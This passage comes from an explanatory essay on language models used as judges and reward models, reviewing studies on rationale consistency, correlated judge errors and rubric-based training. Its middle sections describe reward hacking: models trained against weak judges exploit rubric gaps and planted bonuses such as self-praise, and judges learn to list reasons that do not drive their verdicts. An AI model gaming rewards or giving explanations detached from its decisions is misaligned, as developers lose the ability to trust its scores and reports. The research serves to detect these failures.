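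People's explanations have the same weakness. Lumley's rater took marks off for spelling because a text felt thin. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares models' written reasoning with thinking aloud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into how people reason. A fair study would therefore give human raters the honours header too, with different raters seeing each version. If they mentioned the header in only 10% of the cases where it changed their scores, a model with the same rate would be no worse in this respect.

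That comparison matters less in an appeal, where the student is asking why she got her score. Neither grader's account answers that question if it leaves out a decisive influence. Re-marking the essay without the header would help with either grader, but vocabulary can't be removed in the same way.

A model's advice on how to raise an essay's score is easier to check than its reasons for giving that score. A researcher can ask the model what change would turn a 4 into a 5, make that change and have the model score the essay again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such edits, although not on essay grading, and found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision. Advice that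 looks right to a teacher may therefore be less likely to raise the model's score.

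## What follows for language models that judge other work

Developers also use language models to judge text that other language models wrote. To rank models, they show a judge two answers to the same question, have it pick the better one, and count each model's wins. They also have judges score answers against rubrics, much as an essay grader does, and use those scores in training. A reward model scores another model's outputs so that training can make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some reward models output only a number, while others write a critique first.

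Researchers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people, so a judge, like an essay grader, can pass for the wrong reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes an example, a set of answers written by either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A rule that looked only at which of the two had written an answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. The five judges in the study scored between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the rule. A judge that merely recognised ChatGPT's style could have done about as well as one that assessed the content.

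### Right choices with flawed critiques

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used comparisons for which people had written explanations to check the critiques behind judges' correct choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26.1% of these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 33.6%, and that of a small model trained as a judge in 44.2%. On mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works, a correct answer almost never came with flawed reasoning.

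In one example, a reward model writes that two accounts of the French Revolution are both factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human rater also picks the first, but does so because the second contains errors.

"Flawed" here means that the judge's critique didn't match the main points in the human rater's, so a judge that noticed a real problem the rater had missed would count as flawed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, including for its own critiques, which may have inflated its result.

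### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of check into a score for judges. Rationale consistency is the average share of people's reasons that the judge also gives:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / nₖ)

Here N is the number of comparisons, nₖ is the number of human reasons for comparison k, and Sₖ is the number of those reasons the judge matched, with partial credit for a partial match. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so that a broad remark can't match several.

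The human reasons came from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. The researchers used 1,000 comparisons and had GPT-5 split the explanations into short, separate points, dropping vague remarks and keeping only points about problems. They also built a set of 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators' work. Each judge had to list five reasons before choosing, and another language model matched those reasons to the human reasons.

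In one comparison, a user wanted ads for something called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The human reasons were that the first answer never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 preferred the second answer, as people did, and matched three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice and scored 0. It praised the emoji, and it credited the second answer for a heading that promised "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. (The human reasons aren't beyond question either. If the user meant 100 words, the first answer was within the limit.)

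Across the whole set, o3 and o3-mini agreed with people's choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but a large gap in rationale consistency. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model hiding its goals during training, but nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

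The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4, and it is hard to know how bad that is without a human baseline. The researchers merged the points of several raters into one list, and a single rater may not have made all of them. If a typical rater made half of them, 0.4 would be close to human performance.

### Training a judge on its reasons

The researchers then trained judges in two ways. The first rewarded a judge whenever it picked the answer people preferred. The second multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reasons received no reward.

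The score for reasons is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons early. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. At the first match, the judge has listed one reason and one has matched. At the second, it has listed three and two have matched. The score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third reasons had matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29.

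| | Before training | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on choices alone made the judge's reasons worse. The judge increasingly seemed to pick a winner and then praise it. Judges trained with and without reasons earned nearly the same reward for their choices during training, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the decline. On a harder test, JudgeBench, the larger of two judges scored 82.0% after training on reasons and 75.7% after training without them.

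The improvement in the reasons didn't travel far, though. On creative writing, rationale consistency rose by only 0.014 over the untrained judge.

When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning. A judge can therefore learn to list the reasons people give without basing its choice on them, so even high rationale consistency doesn't show what determined the verdict.

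### When the judge reads more literally than people do

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied a task where the reader has to infer what someone meant. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored all the interpretations and explained its scores. Three people rated each item in a sample of 60.

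In one excerpt, an interviewer reacts with "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model interpreted this as astonishment, and people rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it "introduces information not explicitly stated". In another excerpt, a speaker mentions professional development in passing, and a model wrote that the interviewee discusses professional development. The judge gave this 5 for correctness, but people gave it 2.44, since the remark mainly acknowledged a change of topic. Han and colleagues found that, in the cases with the largest disagreements, the judge penalised inferences that people endorsed and rewarded sentences that stayed close to the source.

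The judge and the raters had different instructions, however. The judge used a faithfulness scale from Amazon, which hosts the judging service. The scale measures whether a response stays grounded in the context and avoids unsupported information, which is different from whether a rationale is faithful. The raters scored accuracy, nuance and coherence. A judge that marks down anything unstated is following Amazon's definition, though perhaps too literally. Giving the judge the raters' rubric would show how much of the disagreement remains.

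The explanations were still useful because they revealed a difference in standards that an average would have hidden. The judge and the raters ranked the five models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.60, and both put the same two models at the bottom. Han and colleagues suggest using judges to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. That may well work, but these rankings are weak evidence for it. Two random rankings of five models share a bottom pair one time in ten, and one of the bottom two models here, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence.

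### Using one judge to check another

A developer who distrusts a judge might have a second one check its verdicts. That helps only if the second judge tends to be right where the first is wrong. In an invented example, two judges each get 20 out of 100 yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second judge will be right on about 16 of the 20 questions the first got wrong. If they share 16 of their errors, it will be right on only 4.

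| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Only one right | 32 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

The second judge disagrees with 16 of the first judge's 20 mistakes when their errors are unrelated, but with only 4 when they share errors. Shared errors also raise the number of questions they agree on from 68 to 92, so the judges look more reliable even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

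Rao and Callison-Burch tested two kinds of judge that seem likely to make different mistakes. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, while language models reason before answering. They had two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three of the cheaper current language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) make the same 5,003 judgments. The work being judged came from nine sets with human labels, including essays from ELLIPSE.

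They then took Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers, 12 from each of the seven sets that used graded levels. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would happen anyway, for example because all the judges are strict. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that same wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and human label, which led them to expect 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

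Combining judges therefore added little. The researchers simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the others to a language model. This system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. Taking the median verdict of several judges didn't reliably beat the best one, and the companies' more expensive models made the same errors.

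Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. But ambiguity alone wouldn't explain why the judges chose the same side, or why they agreed more with each other than with people on all seven graded sets. Several essay studies also found that models agreed more with each other than with people.

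The ELLIPSE essays are a partial exception. The Decider's best version matched the human label on 51.0% of judgments, almost as often as a human rater matched the others (51.4%), while the language models matched it on 14% to 30%. Nearly half of the labels fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up, which makes strict graders look worse than they are. Even so, the Decider's result, which Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain, suggests that judges don't have to share the same standard.

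The useful measure of a second judge as a check on the first is therefore how often it corrects the first one's known mistakes. Overall agreement between the two is nearly useless for this, and a judge from another company or with another design may still make the same errors.

### Training a model against a judge

A judge's criteria matter more when it is used to train a model than when it scores finished work. Developers usually measure the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, where the features it rewards tend to occur alongside quality, as in the two-trait calculation.

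During training, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the features of high-scoring answers become more common. If the judge scores answers higher for mentioning a topic, the model will mention more topics, whether or not its statements about them are true. After thousands of repetitions, answers can have the rewarded feature without the quality that used to accompany it. The original agreement figure then applies to a kind of answer that the model no longer writes. Unlike the experts' attempts to trick e-rater, this process requires only the scores, and nobody has to intend the result.

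Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models scored the same answers but did not influence the training.

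Every 25 rounds, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no rise |
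| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no rise |

When the model was trained with the weak judge, its reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel found that about two-thirds of what the judge newly credited was missing from the answers. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across both judges, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

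*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make them rise while a better judge's scores fall. Tracking both judges' scores during training therefore gives a more useful warning than a single agreement figure measured before training.

The stronger judge made far fewer such errors, but the rubric itself still caused problems. The panel compared answers from before and after training with that judge. When given the medical rubrics, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should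 contain, and very little to things it should avoid. A judge can apply a rubric almost perfectly and still reward worse answers if rubric scores stop tracking quality during training.

The panel was made up of models, so it may have missed errors that it shares with the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues report that its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, so the panel is a reasonable but imperfect reference. The researchers ran each combination of judge and subject only once. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on the medical questions.

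### Which shortcuts training finds first

Nobody knows in advance which features a real judge will wrongly reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known flaw themselves. They trained a small model with a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

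They also measured how closely each feature went with success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, using an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in other answers)

If 60 of 100 successful answers contain the feature and 50 of 100 others do, the ratio is (60/40) / (50/50), or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio below 1 means that the feature is rarer in successful answers. On instruction-following tasks, the results were:

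| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On medical questions, the model exploited three features, again in order from highest ratio to lowest. The researchers conclude that a model learns a shortcut sooner when the shortcut is correlated with good work. That fits the argument about correlated traits, but even the highest ratios, 1.09 and 1.02, are barely above 1. A more cautious reading is that a model takes longer to learn shortcuts that conflict with good work. It might exploit a feature strongly linked to quality, like length in school essays, even sooner, but the experiment didn't include one.

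Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following from 31.7% to 23.7%. After training without the bonus, the model scored 33.3%.

### Where the comparison with essays is weaker

Essay graders are a useful warning about model judges, but some judging tasks are safer. A program can run code against tests or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Developers don't need a judge's opinion in those cases, and a judge's reasons matter less when developers can check its verdicts directly. This safeguard covers only what the program checks, so whether an explanation would help a beginner is still a matter of judgement.

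A judge can also make many mistakes on individual answers and still correctly rank models by their average performance. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's on 60% of questions, and the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time regardless of which model wrote it. The judge will prefer A on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of questions. This understates A's lead, but with enough questions A will still come out ahead. But a hospital that used the same judge to choose which of two answers to send to a patient would send the worse one in a fifth of cases.

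This works only if the judge's errors don't favour either model. If it rewards length and B writes longer answers, adding questions will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The judge's explanations may not reveal the problem, since such explanations rarely mention the irrelevant labels that influence the judgments. A developer could instead have people compare a few hundred of the same answers and check whether the judge's errors favour one model.
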